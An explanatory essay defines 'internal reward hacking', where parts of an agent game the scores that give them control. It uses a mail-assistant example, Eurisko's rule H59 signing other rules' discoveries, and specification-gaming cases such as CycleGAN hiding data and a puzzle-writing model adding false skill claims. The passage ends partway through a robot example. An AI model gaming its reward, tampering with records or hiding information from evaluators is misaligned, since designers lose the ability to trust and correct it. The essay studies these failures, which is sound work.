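# Internal reward hacking: how parts of an agent game the criteria that give them influence

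## Agents made of parts, and how the parts are judged

Internal reward hacking is a failure that can arise in any agent built from components that compete for control of it. The agent measures how good each component is and gives more control to those that score well. A component can therefore gain control by scoring well even if it does nothing for the agent's purpose or damages it. The name comes from machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used "reward hacking" for cases where a designer's written objective has an easy solution that satisfies the formula but defeats the intent. In the paper's example, an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes disables its own vision so that it won't find any. In the internal version, the formula is the agent's own measure of its components, and one of those components exploits it.

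Most interesting agents are made of parts. A rule-based program may hold hundreds of if-then rules, a neural network may have specialised modules, a team of language-model instances divides up a task, and a person may want both to write and to eat. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that the parts of such an agent can work at cross purposes. Unless something settles which part acts, the agent can fail even though each part is sound. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* demonstrates this with a physical foraging robot whose control system imitates the basal ganglia, brain structures that many neuroscientists think choose between actions. Separate channels, such as one for seeking a cylinder and one for picking it up, compete for the motors, and the winner normally suppresses the rest. When the experimenters raised the simulated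 dopamine too far, the losing channels kept driving the motors. The robot then failed in more than half of its runs, and at a still higher setting in all of them, usually because it could not grasp the cylinder.

### The goal, the score and the share of control

For example, a small assistant program might manage one person's mail and appointments using a few dozen rules. Two of them apply when somebody writes to ask for a meeting. Rule A checks the calendar and offers a time. Rule B sends a polite holding reply and files the message. The *external goal*, written U, is what the whole agent is supposed to achieve. The owner wants meetings arranged and kept, so here U is the share of requested meetings that take place.

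The program has no access to U when it chooses a rule, so it keeps a usefulness score for each rule. Eurisko, a rule-learning program of the early 1980s, similarly kept a number for the worth of each of its rules. The program's usefulness score is the *internal criterion*, the measure inside the agent that determines how much influence a part gets. It is written c with the part's index, such as c_A for Rule A. *Influence* is a part's share of control, such as how often the agent chooses it, how much weight it carries or how many copies of it exist. A *part* is any component whose influence can grow or shrink, so the two rules are parts but the fixed code that ranks them is not.

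Suppose the scoring works like this. After each use of a rule the program waits an hour. It records s = 1 if the owner has let the action stand and s = 0 if she has undone it, and then updates

c_i ← c_i + 0.1 (s − c_i).

This is a running average that gives more weight to recent cases, and over many messages it stays close to the fraction of the rule's actions that the owner lets stand. She overrules some of the meeting times that Rule A offers, so c_A settles near 0.80. Rule B's holding replies give her nothing to object to, so c_B settles near 0.95. But 80% of the requests that go to Rule A end in a meeting, compared with only 30% of those that go to Rule B, because most people who get a holding reply never hear back.

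How much this matters depends on how heavily the assistant relies on the score. Suppose it chooses rule i with probability c_i^k / (c_A^k + c_B^k), where a larger k means heavier reliance.

| How the assistant chooses | Requests that go to Rule B | Requests that end in a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score (k = 0) | 50% | 55% |
| In proportion to the score (k = 1) | 54% | 53% |
| Strongly by the score (k = 10) | 85% | 38% |
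| Always the top-scoring rule | 100% | 30% |

The score always accurately measures how often the owner lets an action stand, and she does let Rule B's actions stand more often. The only problem is that U ranks the two rules in the opposite order.

### Why the criterion is nearly always a proxy

Ranking the rules by U itself is hard because the meeting happens three weeks after the reply. By then a reminder rule has fired, another rule has booked a room, and the owner has telephoned twice. The other party may also have been keen to meet anyway. Dividing the praise or blame for an outcome among the parts that produced it is the problem of *credit assignment*. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, introduces the problem with chess, where the question is which moves contributed most to the win, and then applies the same question to single neurons and to the adjustable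 parameters of a network.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. The survey treats the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Feedback is usually late and noisy, so luck is hard to tell from good judgement, and as tasks grow longer each action accounts for a smaller share of the result. The survey covers only credit across time, not how credit is divided among a network's parameters or among several agents. An agent that judges its own parts has to trace the outcome back to the moment that mattered, then divide the credit among the parts that were active at that moment.

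Minsky had run into this difficulty in hardware. In *Reinforcement and Reward*, a chapter of his book *The Society of Mind*, he describes the Snarc, a machine of forty simple agents with more or less random connections. After each success, a reward made every agent more likely to activate the same neighbours again. The Snarc learned easy mazes quickly but never learned to solve hard problems, because an agent might suggest a good turn at one moment and a bad turn at the next, and the reward strengthened both. Rewarding only the last few moments before a success would have avoided reinforcing earlier mistakes, but the machine could then have learned only solutions that take a few steps.

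Agents therefore judge their parts by signs that are readily available. One is a count of past wins, as in the assistant. Another is the approval of some other part, such as a supervising model that accepts or rejects another model's report. A third, standard in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), is predicted value, the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action in a given situation. Pignatelli and colleagues call such values a key proxy for influence, and they give a toy problem in which value and influence differ. The agent makes several moves, but only the first affects the outcome. After a good first move, every later move has the highest possible value even though it has no effect on the reward.

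Better engineering would narrow the gap between c and U, and in some cases close it. A sorting routine can be judged immediately, with very little computation, by whether its output is sorted, so c and U are effectively the same. Such cases are rare outside small, well-defined jobs. Amodei and colleagues note that a designer may have a way to evaluate the true objective, such as asking a human, but find it too expensive to use often. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* makes the same point about institutions. Journal editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept a paper, but they have to decide before anyone has that information.

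Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once it becomes the target of optimisation. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates it with colonial Hanoi, where the French administration paid a bounty for rat tails, and catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed more. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form holds, and that a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are not too rare, favours the strong form. The assistant is a small example of the strong form, because fewer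 meetings take place as it optimises harder for the score.

### When a part is a subagent

Rule B is a part, and calling it an agent would add nothing, because it sends the same reply to every request. A part can fairly be called a *subagent* if it is useful to describe it as pursuing a target of its own. A rough test is whether it finds another route when its usual one is blocked. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) warns that an agent designed to build houses should not start up a subagent that cares only about stairs. By the rough test, a stair-building routine that halts when the timber runs out is only a part, while one that pulls up the floorboards to finish the staircase would count as a subagent. In language-model systems, a subagent is a model instance that has received part of a larger task, and the label usually fits because the instance chooses its own steps.

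The term "subagent" also has a more demanding use. John Wentworth, a theorist of agency, once argued that an agent whose preferences have gaps behaves like a committee of subagents, each with a full set of preferences and a veto. *Why Not Subagents?*, in which he partly takes this back, gives an example in which John and David share one pizza and swap it only if both agree. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but they will not swap anchovy for either of the other toppings, or either of those for anchovy. No single scale of utility describes these choices. If a refusal to swap meant that two toppings were equally good, anchovy would equal both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, but both people prefer pepperoni.

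Wentworth now holds that such a committee can be improved on by its own standards, though he once thought it could not. John promises to allow some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, David promises to allow some from anchovy to pepperoni, and they set the odds so that anchovy turns up as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Subagents that can make such contracts, and that agree about what offers are coming, have a reason to merge into a single agent that maximises one utility function.

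Whether or not the retraction is right, it concerns a different kind of part. Wentworth's committee members have preferences from the outset, and each holds a veto without having to earn it. Coalitional theories of agency, which treat an agent as a bargain among its subagents, also start from members with interests of their own. Internal reward hacking requires only that a part's influence follow its score. Rule B, for example, can take over the assistant's mail even though it has no preferences and cannot sign a contract.

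### Gaming by selection and gaming by planning

Suppose Rule B was written for the weeks when the owner is on holiday. Nobody designed it to exploit anything, and nothing in it represents the score. It gained influence because the assistant kept measuring the wrong thing and acting on the measurement. This is *gaming by selection*, in which a part that happens to score well gains influence, whether or not anything in it is aimed at the score.

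Selection of this sort can do a great deal of damage by itself, as a model of scientific research shows. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that test new hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power W, its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and an effort e between 1 and 100. A laboratory starts a study at each step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so more effort means fewer studies. More effort also lowers the rate of false positives, which is W / (1 + (1 − W)e). Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At each step an older laboratory closes and a new one opens, which copies the methods of a laboratory with a strong publication record, with occasional small random changes. No laboratory cheats, and none changes its methods during its lifetime.

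With W fixed at 0.8 and effort starting at 75, effort still declined generation after generation. The model's formulas imply that a laboratory with an effort of 75 publishes about 8 papers in 100 steps, about 36% of them false, while one with an effort of 1 publishes about 68, of which 88% are false. Laboratories that publish more are more likely to have their methods copied, so low-effort methods spread. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it. Effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications, even though a failed replication took away a hundred times as much credit as the original laboratory had gained from the paper.

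In the terms used here, the laboratories are the parts, the publication count is the internal criterion, reliable knowledge is U, and the number of laboratories that use a method is its influence. The model shows that variation, copying and a flawed measure of success are enough to make science go wrong, but not that real science went wrong this way. Smaldino and McElreath did find that the average power of studies in the social and behavioural sciences to detect small effects stayed near 0.24 for about six decades, despite repeated pleas for improvement. Deliberate careerism would produce the same lack of improvement, and they think both probably contributed.

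Careerism is *gaming by planning*. The part has some model of the criterion and picks actions because they will raise its score, which only a subagent can do. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a designer can tell a subsystem to "do X" without it learning to convince the wider system that it is doing X. In their example, one subsystem forms beliefs, and another acts and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable than the other, fooling the belief-forming subsystem may be easier than doing well. They concede that dividing an agent into two separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic.

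Selection can spread only a trick that some part has already stumbled on and the score has already rewarded, so it needs many trials. A planner can use an exploit that no part has tried, at the first opportunity. If the assistant's programmer began to count a reply as successful only when a meeting followed, Rule B would keep sending its holding reply and its score would fall. A planner that learned of the change would look for a way to make it appear that meetings had followed. Selection and planning also combine, since selection among subagents that plan will favour those that plan to raise their scores. Hiding the criterion from the parts gives some defence against planners, as long as they fail to guess it, but none against selection, because a part like Rule B can be selected without having any information about the score.

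## What counts as internal reward hacking

The clearest documented case comes from Eurisko, a program that scored the worth of each of its rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 to discover useful ideas in any field a user described, as well as new *heuristics*, the rules of thumb that guide such a search. Eurisko is best known for designing the fleets with which Lenat won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. It also wrote a rule called H59, whose score rose almost to the top of the scale because the rule took credit for other rules' discoveries.

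### A rule that signed other rules' work

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program Eurisko stored its knowledge in *units*, records with named fields. Each weapon in the war game had a unit, and so did each heuristic. One field, Worth, held a number from 0 to 1000. The energy gun's Worth, for example, started at 500 and fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make the gun harmless. A separate field, MyWorth, recorded how useful the unit had been to Eurisko as a piece of data. The gun's MyWorth fell only from 500 to 400, after the program had spent some time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons and found little. Another field, MyCreator, named either the person who had typed in the unit or the heuristic that had produced it.

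Worth had some effect on which rules Eurisko used. For each task, the program gathered the heuristics that might help. Other things being equal, it tried specific rules before general ones, fast rules before slow ones, and rules with a higher Worth before those with a lower Worth. It also recorded which rule deserved credit for what. In a run log from March 1981 that Lenat (1981) left among his files, a task to find examples of perfect squares has a priority of 825 and a note crediting heuristic H7.

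H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote for itself, and its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made the rule so good. After watching it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

He gives no formula for how discoverers received credit, but an invented one shows why the trick works so well. Suppose each good conjecture moves the Worth of every rule credited with it a tenth of the way towards 1000, and each poor one moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. A rule that makes its own conjectures and succeeds one time in three will hover around 333. A rule that starts at 500 and adds its name only to other rules' good conjectures never loses Worth, and it reaches 999 after 59 of them.

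Lenat found this sort of trick very hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He gave them this access deliberately. Greiner (1981) notes in *Overview of EURISKO* that essentially everything in the program was explicit and easy to modify, and that the same editing functions worked on its internal components and on ordinary facts about a subject. Lenat had also declined to separate rules that act on concepts from rules that act on other rules. A rule could therefore have rewritten a check for false signatures. Lenat reports that nothing would have stopped a rule from disabling a safeguard, but he does not report that any rule did so.

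Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He had originally planned for Eurisko to improve its own control code, but he probably lost little by giving this up, since by his account the program's attempts to do so had always produced bugs.

The only evidence for this story is a single paragraph by Lenat, the program's author. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, retells it after interviewing Lenat, but in his slightly different version the rule looked for the concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its name in their MyCreator fields. He adds that the rule performed no useful function and had, in effect, learned how to cheat. But Eurisko happened to write a rule with that content, and the scoring rewarded it. H59 itself learned nothing, so this is a case of gaming by selection. An encyclopedia entry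 on LessWrong, an online forum, goes further than Lenat or Johnson and claims that the false signatures would have caused Eurisko to use the rule more often.

For forty years outsiders could not check Lenat's account of H59, because he kept the source code to himself. He died in August 2023. That November a programmer who goes by White_Flame found the code in a public archive of old Stanford files, where a password had protected it during Lenat's lifetime. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another enthusiast soon had the code running with almost no changes, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for doing the same. Neither source mentions H59, and nobody seems to have published a reproduction of it. A rerun without H59 would not refute Lenat, because Eurisko made some of its changes at random, and during the long fleet-design runs Lenat stepped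 in about every twelve hours of machine time to delete some rules and reward others.

### A working definition

The phrase "internal reward hacking" has no settled technical meaning. Lenat wrote of "finessing" the evaluation mechanism, and the formal definition of a hackable reward concerns the objective of a whole agent, not the score of one part. A working definition can start from a single change in one part. Hold the behaviour of all the other parts fixed, and let part i move from behaviour b to behaviour b′. The move is internal reward hacking if

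c_i(b′) > c_i(b) and U(b′) ≤ U(b),

and part i gains influence because c_i has risen. In words, the part's score goes up, the external goal loses or gains nothing, and the part ends up with more control.

The "move" can be a random mutation or a programmer's choice between two versions of a rule, and need not be a decision by the part itself. Rule B, the rule in the mail assistant that sends holding replies, never changed its behaviour, but we can compare it with a version that offers meeting times as Rule A does. With that version, both rules would score 0.80, each would handle half the requests, and 80% of requests would end in a meeting. Switching Rule B to holding replies raises its score to 0.95. If the requests still divided evenly, 55% would end in a meeting. But an assistant that relies strongly on the score sends 85% of requests to Rule B, and only 38% of all requests end in a meeting.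 So of the 42 percentage points lost, 25 come from what Rule B does and 17 from the influence it gains by doing it.

The comparison of U in the definition leaves out those 17 points. It uses the parts' influence as it stood before the move, because it is meant to test whether the behaviour earned the higher score, not what the part later does with its new influence.

Internal reward hacking requires three conditions. The agent must have a *separate criterion*, a measure of the part other than U. There must be *feedback*, so that a higher score brings the part more influence. There must also be *divergence*, meaning that the part can raise its score without raising U.

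H59 clearly meets the first condition, since Lenat wanted useful discoveries, while Worth was a number that the program stored and adjusted itself. H59 also meets the divergence condition, because adding a name to a conjecture doesn't improve the conjecture. The false names may also have done harm. Lenat kept records of where each item came from so that heuristics could look for patterns in them, such as regularities in one rule's attempts, and a rule that analyzed H59's supposed discoveries would have produced false conclusions.

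The case for feedback is weaker. Eurisko preferred rules of higher Worth, but only when other considerations were equal. Lenat documents that H59 captured its criterion, but he does not say that it ran more often or displaced any other rule, so we don't know whether it gained much advantage.

Because the definition holds the other parts fixed, it can miss collusion. Suppose two rules each list the other as a co-discoverer of their own good conjectures. If one stops, its partner's score falls but its own doesn't change, so neither counts as hacking under the definition. We can fix this by treating the pair as one part whenever their behaviour is coordinated, though an outside observer may not easily notice the coordination.

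### Hard cases

A rule can score well by luck. If the mail assistant's owner lets a rule's actions stand half the time, the rule's running average will vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The average will sometimes reach 0.65, and the rule will win requests it doesn't deserve. This is not internal reward hacking, because the rule's behaviour didn't cause the rise. The c and U in the definition therefore have to be expected values. In practice, running the rule again and checking whether the score stays high helps distinguish hacking from luck.

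A part can be discovered by luck and still deserve its score. Eurisko discovered the value of a tiny, purely defensive ship because an otherwise awful fleet happened to include one, and no large enemy ship could hit it. The discovery was an accident, but the ship was in fact hard to hit. Eurisko also inferred from the failure of the energy gun that a weapon useless at some range is probably not worth buying in quantity. According to Lenat, this was good advice reached by mistake, since the gun had actually failed because of enemy armour. Such a rule deserves its influence even though the reasoning behind it was wrong.

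Some parts do no harm beyond using up computing time. These free-riders still count under the definition, which requires only that U gain nothing. The time they use adds up. Lenat expected a rule to take about a minute to run. His work on the war game took 1,300 hours of processor time, in which Eurisko fought about 10,000 simulated battles, according to Johnson. A useless rule that ran once per battle would have used 167 hours, about an eighth of the total. Influence is also a share of a fixed total, so whatever a free-rider gains, some other part loses. Free-riding can do much more damage in artificial markets, where the parts pay one another for the right to act.

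Johnson also describes mutant heuristics that did little except trigger themselves repeatedly, which trapped Eurisko in an infinite loop. This isn't internal reward hacking, because such a rule takes over the program without any help from its score. A better measure of worth therefore wouldn't stop it. A limit on running time helps, as do the records of normal running times that Eurisko used to detect when it might be stuck.

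A part may also help the whole agent by exploiting a loophole in its criterion. In the war game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100 or from 82 to 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Whether a design rule that earns its Worth this way counts as internal reward hacking depends on U, which has to be fixed before looking at what the parts do. If U is winning the tournament, the rule has served U and the definition does not apply. Lenat takes this view, since winning was his aim. If he had wanted to learn about real warships, the same rule would have been a clear case of internal reward hacking, because its score would have risen in the simulated battles while he learned nothing about real ones. He concedes that most of what Eurisko found concerned the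 fine structure of the game's rules.

The mail assistant gives a more awkward example. The program waits an hour before it checks whether the owner has undone an action. Suppose Rule A starts sending its offers just before she leaves her desk for lunch. She overrules as many of them as before, but later, so Rule A's score rises from 0.80 to 0.98 even though 80% of its requests still end in a meeting. By itself, the trick does nothing for U. But an assistant that relies strongly on the score now sends 58% of requests to Rule A, up from 15%, and the share of all requests that end in a meeting rises from 38% to 59%.

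Under the definition, this is internal reward hacking even though it leaves the owner better off. Rule A gamed its score, and the outcome was fortunate because the score had undervalued the rule. This description is more useful than one that measures U after influence has shifted, which would count the same trick as hacking for a bad rule but not for a good one. The owner could do better by fixing the score, since Rule B still handles 42% of her requests.

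Before it found the lunch-hour trick, Rule A served U but lost most of its work because a bad criterion scored it lower than Rule B. A part that loses influence in this way is not hacking anything. Its loss also does not prove that another part is hacking, because a criterion can be unfair to a good part without any rival exploiting it. Lenat's supervision of Eurisko shows how this might happen. When he reviewed the results of a run, he removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those "he understood and liked", so a sound heuristic he failed to understand would have missed the reward. The removals were still useful on the whole, because some of the flawed rules he caught would have wasted enormous amounts of time before Eurisko corrected them.

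A harmful part is not necessarily a reward hacker. In one experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic that classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed the program to eliminate them. Following it fully would have destroyed most of what the program had learned about how to search. But one of the first heuristics Eurisko chose to eliminate happened to be this one, which solved the problem. The heuristic was dangerous, but it did nothing to raise its own score, and its only known effect on influence was to remove its own.

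The last difficult case is a part that falsifies the record used by a sound criterion. Giving credit to whoever discovers a valuable conjecture is a sensible policy, but H59 falsified the list of discoverers. Another rule could have written 999 directly into its own Worth field. Both count as internal reward hacking, even though each rule's true worth as a discoverer is still zero, because Eurisko's internal criterion was the number in the Worth field, however it got there.

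The distinction still matters because the two problems need different repairs. A flawed measure has to be replaced with a better one. More security would not help, because Rule B never touches the assistant's records and would do just as well if they were completely secure. When the measure is sound but the record is forged, the system needs protection of the kind Lenat gave Eurisko, and that protection has to cover the record as well as the code that calculates Worth from it. If the meta-level had guarded only that code, and any rule could still add a name to the list of discoverers, H59 could have kept gaining Worth for discoveries it had not made. Lenat does not say exactly what his protected code contained.

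## How it differs from specification gaming and other failures of proxies

Eurisko's rule H59 exploited a score that the program kept on its own rules. In *specification gaming*, a whole agent instead exploits the objective that its designer wrote. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising results in machine learning, including several clear examples of specification gaming.

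In one example of specification gaming, researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players. In another example, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives at least four levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time, which looked like a breakthrough until the researchers examined its play. The agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Every monster then kept changing its appearance, and sooner or later one next to the agent looked like the Oracle.

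Neither result requires conflict inside the agent. Every part of the boat's controller could have been working perfectly towards the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most published cases are harmless and that designers can usually correct the objective. But they argue that the same gap between the objective and what designers want becomes dangerous in a much more capable agent.

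### When a pair of measures is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a failure of this kind is possible. An agent's *policy* π is its rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect from following that rule. Two reward functions, with expected totals J₁ and J₂, are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

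J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Even if a pair is hackable, it's possible that no agent will make the switch.

Their main theorem shows that almost every proxy is hackable when the agent has enough freedom. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, a reward that depends only on the current step, and a set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, the last condition means that from some policy in the set, the agent can shift its action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither is constant across it, they must rank all its policies identically. The set of all policies meets this condition, as does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one, so training the agent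 well does not avoid the problem.

A coin flip shows why, at least for agents that can remember the result. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which policy is best and which is worst. The agent can flip a weighted coin at the start to choose between these two policies, then follow the chosen one throughout. Suppose also that some policy X scores the same as a coin with a 60% chance of the best policy on the proxy, but the same as one with a 40% chance on the true reward. A fair coin then scores higher than X on the true reward and lower on the proxy, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, each policy must score the same as the same weighted coin on both measures, which means that the measures rank the policies identically.

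The result changes when the agent has only a finite number of policies, for example because it never randomises. If at least two of those policies lead to different patterns of behaviour, every true reward has some proxy that the agent cannot hack and that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

To apply this to internal reward hacking, we can treat the behaviour of one part as the policy and the rest of the agent, held fixed, as part of its environment. The main theorem carries over if the part can see the whole state and vary its choices freely. Few parts can, and this limitation sometimes prevents hacking. Suppose that Rule B, which sends holding replies in the mail assistant, has three possible behaviours. It can offer a time, which leads to a meeting in 80% of cases, send a holding reply, which does so in 30%, or stay silent, which never does. Its internal criterion gives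 it one point for each request that it answers with a date. A holding reply and silence both score 0, but no switch among the three behaviours raises the score while lowering the number of meetings. If the rule can also randomise, the same criterion becomes hackable. Suppose it offers a time for 20% of requests and ignores the rest. Compared with always sending holding replies, its score per request rises from 0 to 0.2, while the share of requests that lead to meetings falls from 30% to 16%.

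Examining each part while holding the others fixed can also miss a failure of the whole agent. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. This reward is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner values that result less. Suppose a separate module controls the cleaning of each room, and each module's criterion is the robot's faulty reward. No module can hack the reward by itself, even though the whole robot can, because the attic module can raise it only by cleaning the attic, which the owner wants, and the other two modules can't affect it.

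The CycleGAN case in Dharna and colleagues' collection shows how two parts of a system can do together what neither could do alone. One network turned aerial photographs into maps, and a second turned the maps back into photographs. Because the system had to recover the original photograph, it learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. Hiding the detail helps only if the second network can use it to reconstruct the photograph.

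Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, the working definition of internal reward hacking also covers free-riding and requires the part to gain influence.

### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. They imagine a *regulator* that cannot observe its goal G directly and keeps whatever scores above a threshold on a metric M. In internal reward hacking, the agent is the regulator and keeps or drops its parts, but a part can also do some optimising of its own.

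In *regressional* Goodhart, M equals G plus random error, so choosing a high M also means choosing a favourable error. Suppose a rule in the mail assistant tries 20 wordings of its reply on 25 messages each, and the owner would let each wording stand 80% of the time. In the trial, the best-scoring wording will stand about 93% of the time. Every imperfect measure has this effect, but Demski and Garrabrant consider it the easiest of the four to correct, because the agent can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. The effect comes from luck rather than hacking, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that it can still do harm when the error has a long tail.

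*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range where the measure was reliable. In a 2018 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, Ha and Schmidhuber built an agent for the shooting game Doom from three parts: one compressed each frame, a predictor modelled what would happen next, and a small controller chose the moves. The controller trained entirely inside the predicted game and found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters there from firing, which would have failed in the real game. It had reached situations unlike those the predictor had learned from, and it could also read the predictor's internal state, which made the predictor easier to fool. This was internal reward hacking, because the training method favoured the controllers that scored best in the predicted game.

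In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. A summarising module that treats length as a cause of quality will pad its summaries without improving them.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a part with its own target. Suppose a subagent in the mail assistant is trying to fill a particular meeting room, but can suggest that room only in replies that the owner never checks. The assistant favours replies that the owner lets stand, so it ends up favouring the room as well. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's metric as M_R = G_R + X and the other agent's as M_A = G_A · X. In this example, X is the owner's inattention. If X averages zero, the subagent's metric is uncorrelated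 with its goal across all cases, but the two become correlated among the cases that the regulator selects.

Whether a case is causal or adversarial depends on motive. The summariser's padding is causal if the module is mistaken about quality, and adversarial if it is trying to please a reviewer that likes long summaries. In a reply to the critical post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim says that he and Garrabrant had presented the adversarial kind as less clear than the others and in need of more work.

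In one system from Dharna and colleagues' collection, a language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the writer began adding comments that claimed skills its code did not need, and the labeller copied the claims. Most of the categories in the puzzle archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles until the researchers let the labeller see only the code. Dharna and colleagues call this lying, but the case is hard to classify because the system had prompted the writer for those skills, and the comments may just have repeated the request.

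None of the four mechanisms depends on a high score bringing more control. Amodei and colleagues describe a failure that does, in which an advertising system shows popular advertisements in larger type. A brief burst of clicks makes an advertisement more prominent, which brings it more clicks and can make it permanently dominant. They treat this as a special case of Goodhart's law. Internal reward hacking always involves such feedback, but luck alone cannot start it.

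### Tampering and learned goals

An agent can also tamper with the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds that an agent could influence the people whose feedback trains a learned reward. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider its boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering.

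A part can also tamper, as H59 did with the inputs to its score. Everitt and colleagues propose designs that leave an agent with no *instrumental goal* to tamper, meaning that tampering would not help it achieve its objective. These designs could work on a subagent that plans, but they would not stop a rule that happens to corrupt its own record and then spreads because its score is high, since the rule has no goals to change.

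The term *mesa-optimiser* also sounds close to internal reward hacking. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training selects the model by a *base objective*, but the model's internal objective, the *mesa-objective*, may be different. The paper calls the problem of closing this gap *inner alignment*, and the problem of matching the base objective to the programmers' intentions *outer alignment*. In its example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody would see the difference until it entered a maze with blue doors and red objects.

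Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimiser is the whole network, not a subagent inside it. The agent that looks for red things also gets its training score by actually reaching the doors, and no part of it has gained influence in a way that undermines the goal. The two ideas overlap when an agent uses separately trained models as its parts, because one of those models could be a mesa-optimiser that games the agent's criterion to further its own objective. It is disputed whether training also produces such parts inside a single network.

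*Goal misgeneralisation* is a similar failure defined by its results, so the term applies whether or not the system searches internally. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the competent pursuit of an undesired goal that worked well in training but works badly in new situations. It can happen even when the designer's specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces it to features that predict reward during training but not elsewhere.

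A planning agent may use one learned model to predict the consequences of its actions and another to evaluate them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the second model is biased, better predictions can make the failure worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently. This failure arises inside the agent, but it is not internal reward hacking unless one of the agent's skills exploits the bias to get itself chosen more often.

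| Failure | Who optimises | Which measure | Where the gap lies | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The whole agent | The objective the designer wrote | Between that objective and the designer's intention | A designer who watches the behaviour, since the reward looks good |
| Internal reward hacking | A part, or selection among parts | The agent's internal criterion | Between that criterion and the external goal | Someone who compares each part's score with its effect on the goal |
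| Reward tampering | Usually the whole agent | The reward as the system computes it | Between the computed reward and the intended one | Someone with a separate record of the reward |
| Misaligned mesa-optimiser | A trained model that searches | Its learned objective | Between the training objective and the learned one | Someone who can inspect the model or test it in new situations |
| Goal misgeneralisation | A trained system | A goal that fitted the training situations | Between the intended goal and the learned one, in new situations | A tester who changes the situation |

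### Two gaps in one robot

The three-room robot can have a gap in its specification, a gap between its parts, or both. Suppose its battery lasts four hours. The attic takes four hours to clean, and the bedroom and kitchen take two hours each, so it can clean at most two rooms. A scheduler scores each module by multiplying its reported speed, in rooms per hour, by the reward for its room. It ignores modules that score zero and runs the others from highest score to lowest until the battery runs out.

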